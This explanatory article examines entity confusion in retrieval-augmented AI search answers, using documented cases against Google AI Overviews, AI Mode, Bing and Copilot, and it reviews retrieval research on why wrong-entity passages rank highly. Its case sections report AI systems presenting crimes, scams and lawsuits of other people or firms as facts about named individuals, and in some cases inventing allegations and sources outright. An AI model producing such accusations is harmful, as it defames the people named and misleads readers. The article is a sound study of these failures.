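# Entity confusion and false accusations in retrieval-augmented AI answers

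## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and how can it mistake one entity for another?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. Researchers named the method in 2020, and much ordinary web search now uses it. Examples include AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, and ChatGPT when it searches the web. Without retrieval, a model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at some date and includes little or nothing about most small companies and private people. Fetched documents supply the missing information and give the reader sources to check.

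Retrieval-augmented systems can also make an error called entity confusion, which means attributing to one entity what a source reports about another. An entity is a particular person, company or other thing, as distinct from its name. If the source reports a fraud or a prison sentence, the answer becomes a false accusation, often with a link to an accurate page.

### From question to answer

In an invented example, a homeowner in Leeds types "Is Corvane Roofing reliable?" into a search engine that gives AI answers. Two unrelated firms have that name, one in Leeds and one in Bristol, and a court has fined the Bristol firm for taking deposits and never starting work.

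The system begins by turning the question into search queries. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. Its example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, for which the model might search separately for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after the first results come in. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8, and the follow-up query, "CHS-114 conference 2025", contains a name the researcher never typed. For the roofer, the queries might be "Corvane Roofing reviews" and "Corvane Roofing complaints". ChatGPT can also use a rough location from the user's internet address, which would help here if the query included "Leeds".

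Those queries run against an index that the operator built beforehand. In many systems the index holds passages, or chunks, which are pieces of documents. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) used a copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages. A retriever then ranks the passages by how well they match the question, commonly by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. Google uses its existing search ranking for this step. In the Corvane case, the news report about the fine closely matches "Corvane Roofing complaints", probably better than anything on the web about the Leeds firm does, because that firm has given nobody cause to complain.

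The highest-ranked passages go into the prompt, the text the model works from. Chiang and Lee used the top five, each with a number and a title, and told the model to write an accurate biography using only the search results and to cite them. They also warned it that some of the results might be irrelevant. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of the prompt.

The last step is to link the answer to its sources. According to Google's documentation for developers who use its Gemini models, the developer receives the answer along with a list of web sources and a set of records. Each record links part of the answer, identified by its first and last character, to one or more of those sources. In Google's example, about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, the first sentence is linked to one page and the second to two. The records have no field for which entity a page is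 about.

So the homeowner might read, "Corvane Roofing repairs slate and flat roofs in Leeds. A court fined the company for taking deposits without starting work." Each sentence links to a real page that supports it.

### A name and its bearer

The two roofing firms share only a name. Chiang and Lee define a named entity as a real-world object that a proper noun can denote, and a mention as a specific place in a text where someone refers to it. A retriever has only mentions to work with. Matching a mention to the right entity takes a further step called entity linking, which means deciding which known entity a name refers to and attaching that entity's identifier. Google and OpenAI don't list this step in these public descriptions, but the descriptions are short and the companies may well do something similar internally.

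Shared names are common enough for this to matter. Chiang and Lee drew 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia and found that each belonged, on average, to 4.6 people or things with their own pages. Wikipedia's editors help distinguish them by adding labels to some page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", but most pages on the open web have no such label. Chiang and Lee left those labels in the prompt so the models could use them, yet four of the five models, all from 2023, still tended to merge different people into one.

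When people read an ordinary list of search results, they decide for themselves which results are about the same person, usually without noticing. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI and defamation since 2023, says in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Large Libel Models* that someone who sees two separate stories about two men with similar names may well realise that they are different men. Readers lose that chance when an AI answer merges the stories.

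### Four kinds of confusion

The simplest case involves two people with the same name. For example, an answer about Tom Arkwell the dentist might include the drink-driving conviction of Tom Arkwell the plumber. Chiang and Lee give a real example, a model's biography of John Hemming, the historian and explorer of the Amazon. The biography starts out correctly, but then says he went to the grammar school of a second John Hemming and earned the Oxford physics degree of a third.

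The names do not have to be identical. A search for the surgeon Elin Marsten can bring up the suspension of the surgeon Ellen Marsden. In a similar case in 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing combined the career of Jeffery Battle, a veteran who teaches aeronautics, with the prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of trying to join the Taliban, despite the different spelling and the middle name. Volokh reported the case on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*.

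An answer can also confuse a person's role, even when nobody else shares the name. For example, it might name a journalist who covered a poisoning trial as the poisoner. The system has retrieved the right document and she appears in it, so a better check on names would not catch the error. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) recounts how Microsoft's Copilot described a German court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered for years. Forrester, a search consultant, attributes this to the reporter's byline, which stood next to the crimes in his own articles. Similarly, in 2023 ChatGPT named the Australian mayor Brian Hood as a convicted briber in an affair he had exposed (Browning, 2026, *Libel by Chatbot?*). ChatGPT may have retrieved nothing in Hood's case, which would mean the confusion came from the model's parametric knowledge.

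Finally, an AI answer can take a claim about one entity and apply it to another that shares only its trade or topic. For example, an answer about a Leeds locksmith might repeat complaints from an article on overcharging locksmiths that never mentions the firm. Wolf River Electric, a US solar company, sued Google over this kind of error. According to Browning, Google's AI named the company as a defendant in a lawsuit that Minnesota's attorney general had brought against other solar companies. The Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 probably involved the same kind of error. It concerned an AI Overview that, according to *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026), wrongly described the publisher Verlagshaus24 as running subscription scams.

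Real cases do not always fit just one of these. Forrester describes a September 2026 order from a court in Aachen about an answer that attributed another man's criminal proceedings to a doctor. Both men were former university professors. Forrester's explanation, which is a practitioner's interpretation and not an experimental result, is that a system fetches documents that match on the name and also on attributes around it, such as role, institution, city, industry or a recent event. The more of these attributes two entities share, the less closely their names need to match for the system to confuse them.

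### True sentences, false paragraph

The first of the two sentences about Corvane Roofing is true of the Leeds firm, and the second is true of the Bristol firm. Together they say that a roofer in Leeds pockets deposits, which is true of neither firm. The false claim arises because "the company" in the second sentence seems to refer to the firm in the first.

Chiang and Lee found that Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, merged two people named Dick Hanley. It wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man from American football. Wikipedia supports each fact, so a checker looking at them separately would pass them all.

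The study compares the number of entities a paragraph's facts come from with the number of people a reader with no outside knowledge would think it describes. If the facts come from three men and the reader sees one, the paragraph misleads. But given the name Joseph F. Smith, a model in the study wrote about a president of the Latter-day Saints and then about "Joseph F. Smith, an American politician from Pennsylvania". That answer also drew on more than one entity, but any reader can see that it describes two people. Passages about the wrong entity therefore do not have to produce a false accusation, provided the wording distinguishes the people who share a name.

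A claim is grounded if the fetched or cited source supports it for the entity the claim is about, so a supporting link alone is not enough. Chiang and Lee note that a paragraph can be false even if its citations are perfect.

Lawyers call this pattern "libel by juxtaposition", libel being written defamation. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024) uses the term for AI output that places truthful information about two different people or entities side by side, so that it all seems to concern only one. The standard example is Battle. Volokh locates the falsehood in the transition "However, Battle was sentenced", since the material on each man was accurate and Volokh knew of no other website that had connected them. The legal term is narrower than entity confusion because it requires true facts about each of two parties, so it doesn't cover the court reporter whom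 Copilot falsely described as a criminal.

### Errors that look similar

Some false accusations have no source. In 2023 ChatGPT accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexually harassing students and, as Browning recounts, cited a *Washington Post* article that does not exist. The model made the story up rather than confusing Turley with another professor.

Outdated facts are another kind of error, in which the answer identifies the right entity but describes something that is no longer true. For example, the Leeds roofer might have gone into administration but come out of it years ago. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to check when a source was published or last updated.

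An answer can also be wrong because it accurately repeats a false source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an example from February 2025, when an AI Overview presented "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact, based on an April Fool's joke. Comparing the answer with the cited page would have shown no discrepancy.

Overstatement is perhaps the error closest to entity confusion. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh distinguishes it from both invention and the merging of two people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto assets, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register the offering. He sued Google and X over AI answers stating that a federal court had found he committed fraud. The answers identified the right man and the right case but overstated the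 court's finding.

The word "hallucination" is often used for all of these errors. Shao defines it as plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information, which would cover every example so far. Usage varies among lawyers. Attorneys who spoke to The Daily Record (2025) reserve the word for information that an AI system fabricates entirely, while Browning applies "libel by hallucination" to any untrue output, including the Hood and Wolf River cases. That seems too broad, because the bribery affair and the Minnesota lawsuit were both real, with real culprits or defendants, and someone checking whether a source existed would have found a real one.

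A more useful test is whether the accusation is true, or at least on record, of someone else. Browning acknowledges that his categories overlap, citing the case of Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a real lawsuit and asked for a summary. The chatbot replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters was not a party to the case. He says the complaint contained no such allegation against him, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports his position that every statement of fact in the summary was false. The model invented the embezzlement allegation. Wolf River's case differs because the attorney general had sued solar companies, and the answer wrongly included Wolf River among them.

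## What happened in the documented cases?

For seven incidents, the public record shows roughly what the false answer was and whose facts it used. Courts have found the answer false in two of them, both in Germany, in urgent proceedings in which a sworn statement can be enough evidence. Four more rest on plaintiffs' allegations in US and Canadian lawsuits, and the seventh rests on press reports.

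### Verlagshaus24

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints. The publishing house went to court together with a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. The judgment is available in German as LG München I (2026) and in English translation as Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026).

When a user typed "Verlagshaus24" into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google did not dispute. On 20 January 2026, a search for those two words produced an AI Overview that began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices", misspelling GeraMond. It added that people often perceived the firm as a scam, especially in connection with subscription traps, and named two other companies in brackets after mentioning the traps.

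The overview listed accusations under the heading "Features of the alleged scam". According to the list, customers slid unknowingly into paid subscriptions, and those who didn't pay heard from debt collectors. Digital content allegedly stayed locked after payment, and nobody answered the phone or replied to letters. The firm was also accused of using different names to make itself hard to identify, and the examples again included the two other companies. The overview included advice not to pay unjustified demands, to object by registered letter and to look for a specialised lawyer. It ended with a warning to be "extremely cautious" because this was a well-known scam.

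A repeat search on 26 January produced a different text, which began, "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices in connection with Verlagshaus24", and added in brackets that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" one of the two other companies. That company's name, like the shop's, combines the German word for a publisher with the number 24. The accusations had also changed. According to the new text, many victims had received unexpected invoices for company listings or "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls they could not remember.

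The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with either company. Google offered nothing specific to rebut it, so LG München I treated the connection as untrue. The court also compared the overviews with their sources and found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other business. The first source listed, a law firm's article with a title beginning "Beware of", did not mention the publishers, yet the court found that the accusation about invoices after phone calls recognisably came from it.

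This case shows the error more clearly than the other six because one can trace a single accusation from a page about one company to an answer about another. The court did not examine whether the article was right about its own subject, and it made no finding against either of the other companies. The judgment does not explain how Google's system linked them with Verlagshaus24. The similar names and shared trade are the obvious possible causes.

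The overview of 20 January probably mixed real complaints about the publishers with claims about other companies. Google pointed to review sites and forums where the publishers' own customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders, poor service and changes of name and web address. The court replied that anonymous reviews did not prove any of this, and that none mentioned customers subscribing unknowingly. It treated the statements about locked content and unanswered letters as untrue because Google had not shown them to be true, which is a weaker finding than the one about the "also known as" link.

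The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, where they submitted the complaint again. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced a text with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Later searches produced other overviews with an express warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the "dubious" company mentioned in similar contexts. The court did not assess whether the overview's description of that company was accurate. Google told the court that a machine-learning revision had removed the original text. It also argued that it did not know whether the companies were connected, although it had published an overview that equated two of them.

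On 28 May 2026 the court held Google responsible for both overviews as its own statements and banned most of the claims in an interim order. It refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because they had not shown it to be false. It also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found that neither overview contained this statement. That finding is odd, because the 20 January text, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

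The publishers complained of continuing harm to their business. They were asking for an order to stop and named no sum for losses.

### Wolf River Electric

Autocomplete was also involved in the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, lists suggestions such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Employees found the first false answer on or around 2 September 2024. It began "According to recent news reports" and said the company "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices.

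In April 2022 the attorney general announced a lawsuit involving ten solar-related parties, none of them Wolf River. Google cited that announcement, along with a KROC News report on the same case, a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees and a customer review on Angie's List. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that none of these sources mentioned Wolf River, but the complaint makes that claim only about the announcement and the KROC report. Google also cited a Better Business Bureau review of Wolf River itself for its claims about sales pressure and poor installation. The system therefore seems to have combined pages about the company with pages about the lawsuit. This is confusion by shared trade, since Wolf River's name doesn't resemble any of the defendants' names quoted in the complaint.

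The details varied by search. One answer dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River among several "solar lending companies" and then described consent judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Wolf River Electric points out that it does not lend money. The advice to readers also varied, and some answers suggested filing a complaint against the company with the attorney general.

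According to PPC Land, Wolf River learned that several customers had done so. A false answer can therefore lead to genuine complaints that a later answer could cite.

The company has better evidence of loss than any other plaintiff here. PPC Land lists three cancellations from March 2025, citing the complaint. One customer ended a $39,680 contract after finding lawsuits in a Google search, another cancelled a $150,000 system, and a non-profit withdrew projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". According to Deccan Herald, the terminated contracts in the complaint total $388,000. The chief executive also said in an interview that competitors had used the false claim to win over potential clients.

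Wolf River's larger figures are harder to assess. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company put its 2024 damage at $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint and later estimated the total at between $110 million and $210 million. The three cancellations on PPC Land's list all date from 2025 and total less than 2 per cent of the 2024 figure, so they cannot support it on their own.

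Google's spokesperson told reporters that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that the company had acted quickly once it knew of the problem. Wolf River's executives say they tried Google's correction tools without success before suing. Deccan Herald reports that in November 2025, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced a statement that the company was facing the attorney general's lawsuit, along with advice that customers complain to that office because it was "already involved with the company".

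No court has yet ruled on whether the answers were false or who is to blame for them. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed a deadline.

### Ashley MacIsaac and Jeffery Battle

In two cases the confusion seems to have started with a person's name. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports an allegation by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, that an AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender. It allegedly listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and included a statement that he was on the national sex offender registry.

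MacIsaac learned of this in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologised publicly. Search Engine Journal does not report the search terms used.

MacIsaac has said in interviews that the claims came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press (2026). No court has tested this explanation. Google's spokesperson said in December that AI Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing", and that the company uses cases where they misinterpret web content to improve its systems. The summary has since disappeared. In his lawsuit, MacIsaac alleged that Google had never contacted him, apologised or retracted the claim.

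He sought at least $1.5 million, but a notice of discontinuance ended the suit on 29 July 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026). The case will therefore produce no finding on what went wrong.

The Battle case, from 2023, is better understood because both men's histories were public. Microsoft's Bing combined the career of Jeffery Battle with the crime of Jeffrey Leon Battle. According to *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025), Bing's answer attributed to Jeffery Battle an eighteen-year prison term and a guilty plea to charges of seditious conspiracy and waging war on the United States.

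Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023. Lambert mentions no cancelled contract or lost job to support that figure. Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration, and the court agreed. As of October 2025, the docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

### Martin Bernklau and James Keene

Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot dealt with his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), it described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. He had covered trials for abuse, violence and fraud, so Copilot had confused the reporter with the defendants, not with someone who shared his name.

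There are two explanations, neither based on a test of the system. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, assumes in his Nieman Lab article that Bernklau's reports were in the model's training data and that his name had become statistically associated with the crimes. Forrester attributes the error to Bernklau's byline appearing next to the crimes in the articles. If Thorne is right, the error came from the model's parametric knowledge, and removing the articles from the search index would not have fixed it. Forrester's explanation would also fit a system that had just retrieved the articles and misread them.

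Microsoft added an automatic response to questions about Bernklau that explains the error and says he is not guilty of any of the accusations. This protects only him, so other court reporters would presumably have to discover their own cases before getting a similar fix. The article reports no financial loss or lawsuit.

James Keene's case may be similar. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his allegations. In late May 2025, Google stated that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia", and it later added that the sentence was for murdering three women. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. When someone asked about his net worth, Google answered that the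 name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".

In the series, the FBI sends Keene into a prison to win the confidence of a suspected serial killer. The overview may have attributed that man's life sentence to Keene, much as Copilot attributed the defendants' crimes to a reporter. This is an inference from the plot, though, and Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint does not identify a source for the error.

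Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025, and again after 27 June. He alleges that the company apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. According to the amended complaint, an AI Overview on 15 June 2026 still described him as serving life without parole, now in Butner, North Carolina. Other overviews from the summer and autumn of 2026 allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". In his complaint, Keene denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin. These later descriptions may be exaggerations of facts about Keene himself rather than entity confusion.

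Google argued in court that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact because they come with disclaimers, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). In September 2026, a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true, and Keene filed his amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny notes that the amount claimed is at least $2.5 million on the complaint's first page but "$250.000.000" in a later passage, a difference the complaint does not explain.

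### The professor in the Aachen case

The most recent case involves Google's AI Mode, a part of Google Search in which a model writes a full answer to the query. It affected a doctor who was a professor and head physician at a German university hospital until the end of June 2026. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* by the German lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026), a colleague alerted the doctor on 28 August to the results of a search for his name together with "Freistellung". The word means release from one's duties, and employers often use it for staff they no longer want at work.

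The answer said that the hospital had released him, that a court had convicted him of a crime and that he had been through several labour court cases. All of this concerned another former university professor. Pfitzer does not say whether the two men had similar names, but the facts he gives suggest that their shared role caused the confusion. The query may also have contributed. The doctor had just left his hospital, but if no web page mentioned a "Freistellung" in his case, the closest match would have been a page about someone else's.

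He wrote to Google the same day and explained the mistake. Google told him it would take no action. A formal warning from his lawyer on 15 September also failed, and a new search with additional terms produced similar texts.

On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen issued an interim order prohibiting three versions of the text. The doctor had submitted a sworn statement that the claims were untrue, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. This evidence of a mix-up is unusually strong for urgent proceedings. Pfitzer mentions no claim for financial loss.

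Google's responses in the two German cases suggest that reporting an error may not be enough to get it corrected. Google referred the publishers to a form and, three weeks later, asked them for more information. It refused the doctor's request. Microsoft did correct its answers about Bernklau, after his case had been in the news.

### The cases compared

| Case and system | Search | Whose facts they were | Kind of confusion | Loss alleged | Operator's response | Court finding on the facts |
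|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verlagshaus24, Google AI Overviews | Name and "Betrugsmasche" | Partly other companies' | Similar name, shared trade | Harm to business, no sum | Asked for more information; text later changed | Link to other companies untrue (interim) |
| Wolf River Electric, Google AI Overviews | Name and "lawsuit", among others | Other solar companies' | Shared trade | $388,000 in contracts; $24.7 million for 2024 | Said it acted quickly; false answer still there in November 2025 | None yet |
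| Ashley MacIsaac, Google AI Overview | Not reported | A man's with the same surname, by his account | Shared surname | Cancelled concert; $1.5 million sought | Said it learns from such errors; summary gone | None; suit ended |
| Jeffery Battle, Microsoft Bing | Not reported | Jeffrey Leon Battle's | Similar name | $25 million sought | Had the case sent to arbitration | None as of October 2025 |
| Martin Bernklau, Microsoft Copilot | Name and location | Defendants' in trials he covered | Role | No sum reported | Added an automatic correction | No lawsuit reported |
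| James Keene, Google AI Overviews | Net worth, among others | Possibly a prisoner's in his own story | Probably role; some overstatement | At least $2.5 million sought | Alleged private apology; relied on disclaimers in court | None yet |
| Aachen professor, Google AI Mode | Name and "Freistellung" | Another former professor's | Shared role | No sum reported | Refused to act | Claims untrue (interim) |

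## How do documents about the wrong entity get retrieved?

In the Verlagshaus24 and Wolf River cases, Google cited pages about other companies. A retriever can return such pages because it ranks passages by how well they match the wording or subject of a query, and a passage can closely match both without being about the right company.

### Matching words and matching meanings

Retrievers compare queries with passages in two main ways, the older of which is word matching. The standard formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each query word it contains, with more points for words that are rare in the collection, and adjusts for the passage's length. A match on an unusual company name therefore adds a lot to the score. But if the query contains "scam" and the passage only contains "fraud", the passage gets no points for "scam".

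Embedding matching copes better with synonyms. A language model turns the query and every passage into embeddings, and the retriever looks for passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the query's embedding, p is the passage's embedding, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

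The following example uses invented embeddings of three numbers each. The first number stands for resemblance to company A's name, the second for accusations of fraud and the third for ordinary business matters. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such neat meanings. Company B has a name similar to A's, while company C is in the same trade as A but has a different name.

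| Text | Name | Accusation | Ordinary business | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "company A scam" | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Warning about company B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Warning about company C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Neutral page about company A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

For the warning about B, the top of the fraction is 1×1 + 2×3 + 0×1 = 7 and the bottom is √5 × √11 ≈ 7.42, so the score is about 0.94. The neutral page about A has the right name but doesn't mention scams, so it comes last, behind even the warning about C. A page that accused A, with the numbers 2, 3 and 0, would score 0.99 and come first. No such page exists because nobody has accused A of anything, so the warning about B comes first instead.

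The word "scam" in the query causes this order. Without it, the query is only "company A", with the numbers 1, 0 and 0, and the neutral page scores 0.89 while the warning about B scores 0.30.

Word matching would probably do better here, since A's exact name is rarer than the word "scam" and appears only on A's page. It would not help with the two firms called Corvane Roofing, because the report about the Bristol firm contains every word of "Corvane Roofing complaints".

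### When the subject outweighs the name

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) reports this effect in a collection of 508,714 passages from the risk sections of annual reports that 5,210 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amin asked which manufacturing and supply-chain risks the drug maker Moderna had disclosed. The eight passages with the highest cosines all discussed supply-chain risk, but they came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA, not Moderna.

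The same question had worked when the collection covered only one month of filings. As the collection grew, other companies' passages on the subject presumably crowded out Moderna's. This matters for web search, which covers far more companies.

The test used a small embedding model that could process only about the first thousand characters of each 1,400-character passage, and Amin accepts that a different setup might have done better. Companies also tend to write "we" in their risk sections, so many of Moderna's passages may not have contained its name.

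Amin's system labelled each passage with its company's name and instructed the model not to guess. In 60 attempts at 20 questions, the model using this kind of retrieval made no false statements, even when given the wrong passages, and declined to answer 39 times.

Questions about several companies at once are harder. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), which also used company filings, retrieval failed to find passages on all the relevant companies for 57.6% of such questions.

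Names affect embeddings, at least when they change completely, but similar names are harder to separate. *What is in a name?* (2025) replaced the names of people and countries in a set of texts and compared the embeddings before and after. For two of OpenAI's embedding models, the average cosine similarity was between 0.74 and 0.80, where 1 would have meant that the names made no difference. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compared 50 entities that were all called John but had different surnames. With one common measure, the scores for similar names overlapped heavily with those for exact matches, though cosine similarity and a shorter form of text separated them better.

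A small word can also reverse the meaning of a passage while barely changing its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long, nearly identical sentences about grants, one of them negated, whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If this one example is typical, a page stating that company A has nothing to do with a scam would rank about as high as a page accusing it of involvement.

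In some tests, retrievers give too much weight to the name in the question. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote 250 pairs of passages and tested eight retrievers on them. One passage in each pair was short and repeated the name in the question but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Even the best retriever ranked the passage with the answer higher in only 8% of pairs. Passages also scored higher when they spelled a name exactly as the query did.

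This result seems to conflict with the Moderna result, perhaps because the questions were different. Fayyaz and colleagues asked short factual questions about one named thing, so the name made up much of each question. Amin's question was mostly words about risk. A retriever may return a namesake when the name dominates the question, or another firm in the same trade when the subject dominates.

### Rare names

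Small companies and private people have a further disadvantage, because the text used to train an embedding model contains few or no examples of their names.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, showed the effect with simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They generated up to 1,000 questions for each of 24 types of fact and checked whether the answer appeared in the top 20 passages. It did for 72.0% of the questions with word matching, but for only 49.7% with DPR, then a leading embedding retriever. For birthplace questions, the figures were 75.3% with word matching and 25.4% with DPR. DPR did better on a popular set of more general questions, scoring 80.1% compared with 64.4% for word matching.

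DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse as entities became rarer, while word matching was less sensitive to rarity. The researchers plotted DPR's embeddings and found that passages about birthplaces clustered together. The embeddings captured that a passage was about a person's birthplace much better than they captured who the person was. Further training on birthplace questions about other people raised accuracy to 73.9%.

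Newer embedding models have narrowed this gap but not closed it everywhere. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on two sets of questions, counting how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages. For the rarest entities in PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity, word matching succeeded 62.6% of the time and NV-Embed, the best of the newer models, 55.0%. For well-known entities, NV-Embed led by 89.9% to 53.8%. On the other set, from Sciavolino and colleagues, the two methods performed about equally for the rarest entities.

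Zhang and colleagues then trained an older embedding model on extra questions about obscure entities, which raised its score for the rarest group in PopQA from 52.3% to 74.5%. The weakness therefore comes from the training rather than from embeddings themselves. To fix it, a search company would have to do such training for names across the whole web.

*With Argus Eyes* (2026) points out that retrievers are weak on the same obscure subjects as a model's parametric knowledge, so adding retrieval does not by itself solve the problem. These studies measured missed answers and did not check whom the retrieved passages were about. But a retriever set to return a fixed number of passages will return that many even when it misses the right ones, and the nearest candidates are often passages of the same type about other people.

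### Better-known namesakes

When two people share a name, documents about the more famous one tend to come first in retrieval results. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested this with groups of Wikipedia subjects that share a name. There were 2,093 groups of people and 5,237 of other things. One group contains Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the jazz trombonist. Every question includes a clue to which one it is about, as in "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" The researchers used page views to decide which member of each group was best known.

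They use "entity confusion" in a narrower sense than here, for the share of questions where a page about a namesake ranks above the correct page. On questions about people, the results were:

| Retriever | Best-known person | Lesser-known people |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR (embeddings) | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK (entity linking) | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (entity linking) | 3.7% | 28.7% |

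Word matching did well on rare names but worst on shared ones, which makes sense because an identical name scores the same no matter whose it is. Chen and colleagues suggest that TF-IDF, a relative of BM25, may also favour famous people because their Wikipedia pages are longer and repeat the search terms more often. The difference in accuracy tended to grow with the gap in popularity.

The questions were specific enough to answer. In a small study, seven participants picked the correct page for every question about a person when shown three candidates. The retrievers were right between 43% and 80% of the time on the same task.

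A recent test shows that shared names still cause retrieval errors. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, studied AI research papers, many of which introduce methods with the same short name. PRISM alone appears in 148 titles. They searched for 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 similar papers with unique names, adding three informative words from each paper's summary to the query. When BM25 searched the titles, the right paper came first for 85.1% of the unique names but only 59.4% of the shared ones. With an embedding model and an index that included the summaries, the gap shrank from 25.7 percentage points to 6.9. Enough detail in both the query and the index therefore removes much of the disadvantage of a shared name.

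Finding the right document is harder when entities with the same name also share a subject. When only two papers had the same name, BM25 picked the right one in 80.9% of cases if they were on different topics and 63.4% if they were on the same topic. The same-topic group had only 71 papers, but it resembles the case of two roofers called Corvane, where words about roofing don't distinguish the firms.

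Fame may also affect retrieval through what the retriever learned in training, since embedding retrievers are built on language models. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) wrote pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer they gave to a question. They then measured the probability that the underlying model assigned to each answer before any retrieval. In all eight retrievers they tested, passages tended to score higher when the model assigned their answer a higher probability, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

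The effect was weaker but still present when the passage with the expected answer was about the wrong relationship and the other passage was about the right one. A query about an obscure person named Abe Lincoln could therefore bring up passages with facts the model associates with the president. Avigad and colleagues did not test namesakes, and their template sentences are much simpler than real web pages.

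### Passages that have lost the name

Cutting a document into passages can separate a statement from the name of the entity it describes. A news report might name Corvane Roofing of Bristol in its headline and opening paragraph and then continue, "The company took deposits from 14 customers and never started work." If the report is cut just before that sentence, the second passage contains the accusation but not the company's name or city.

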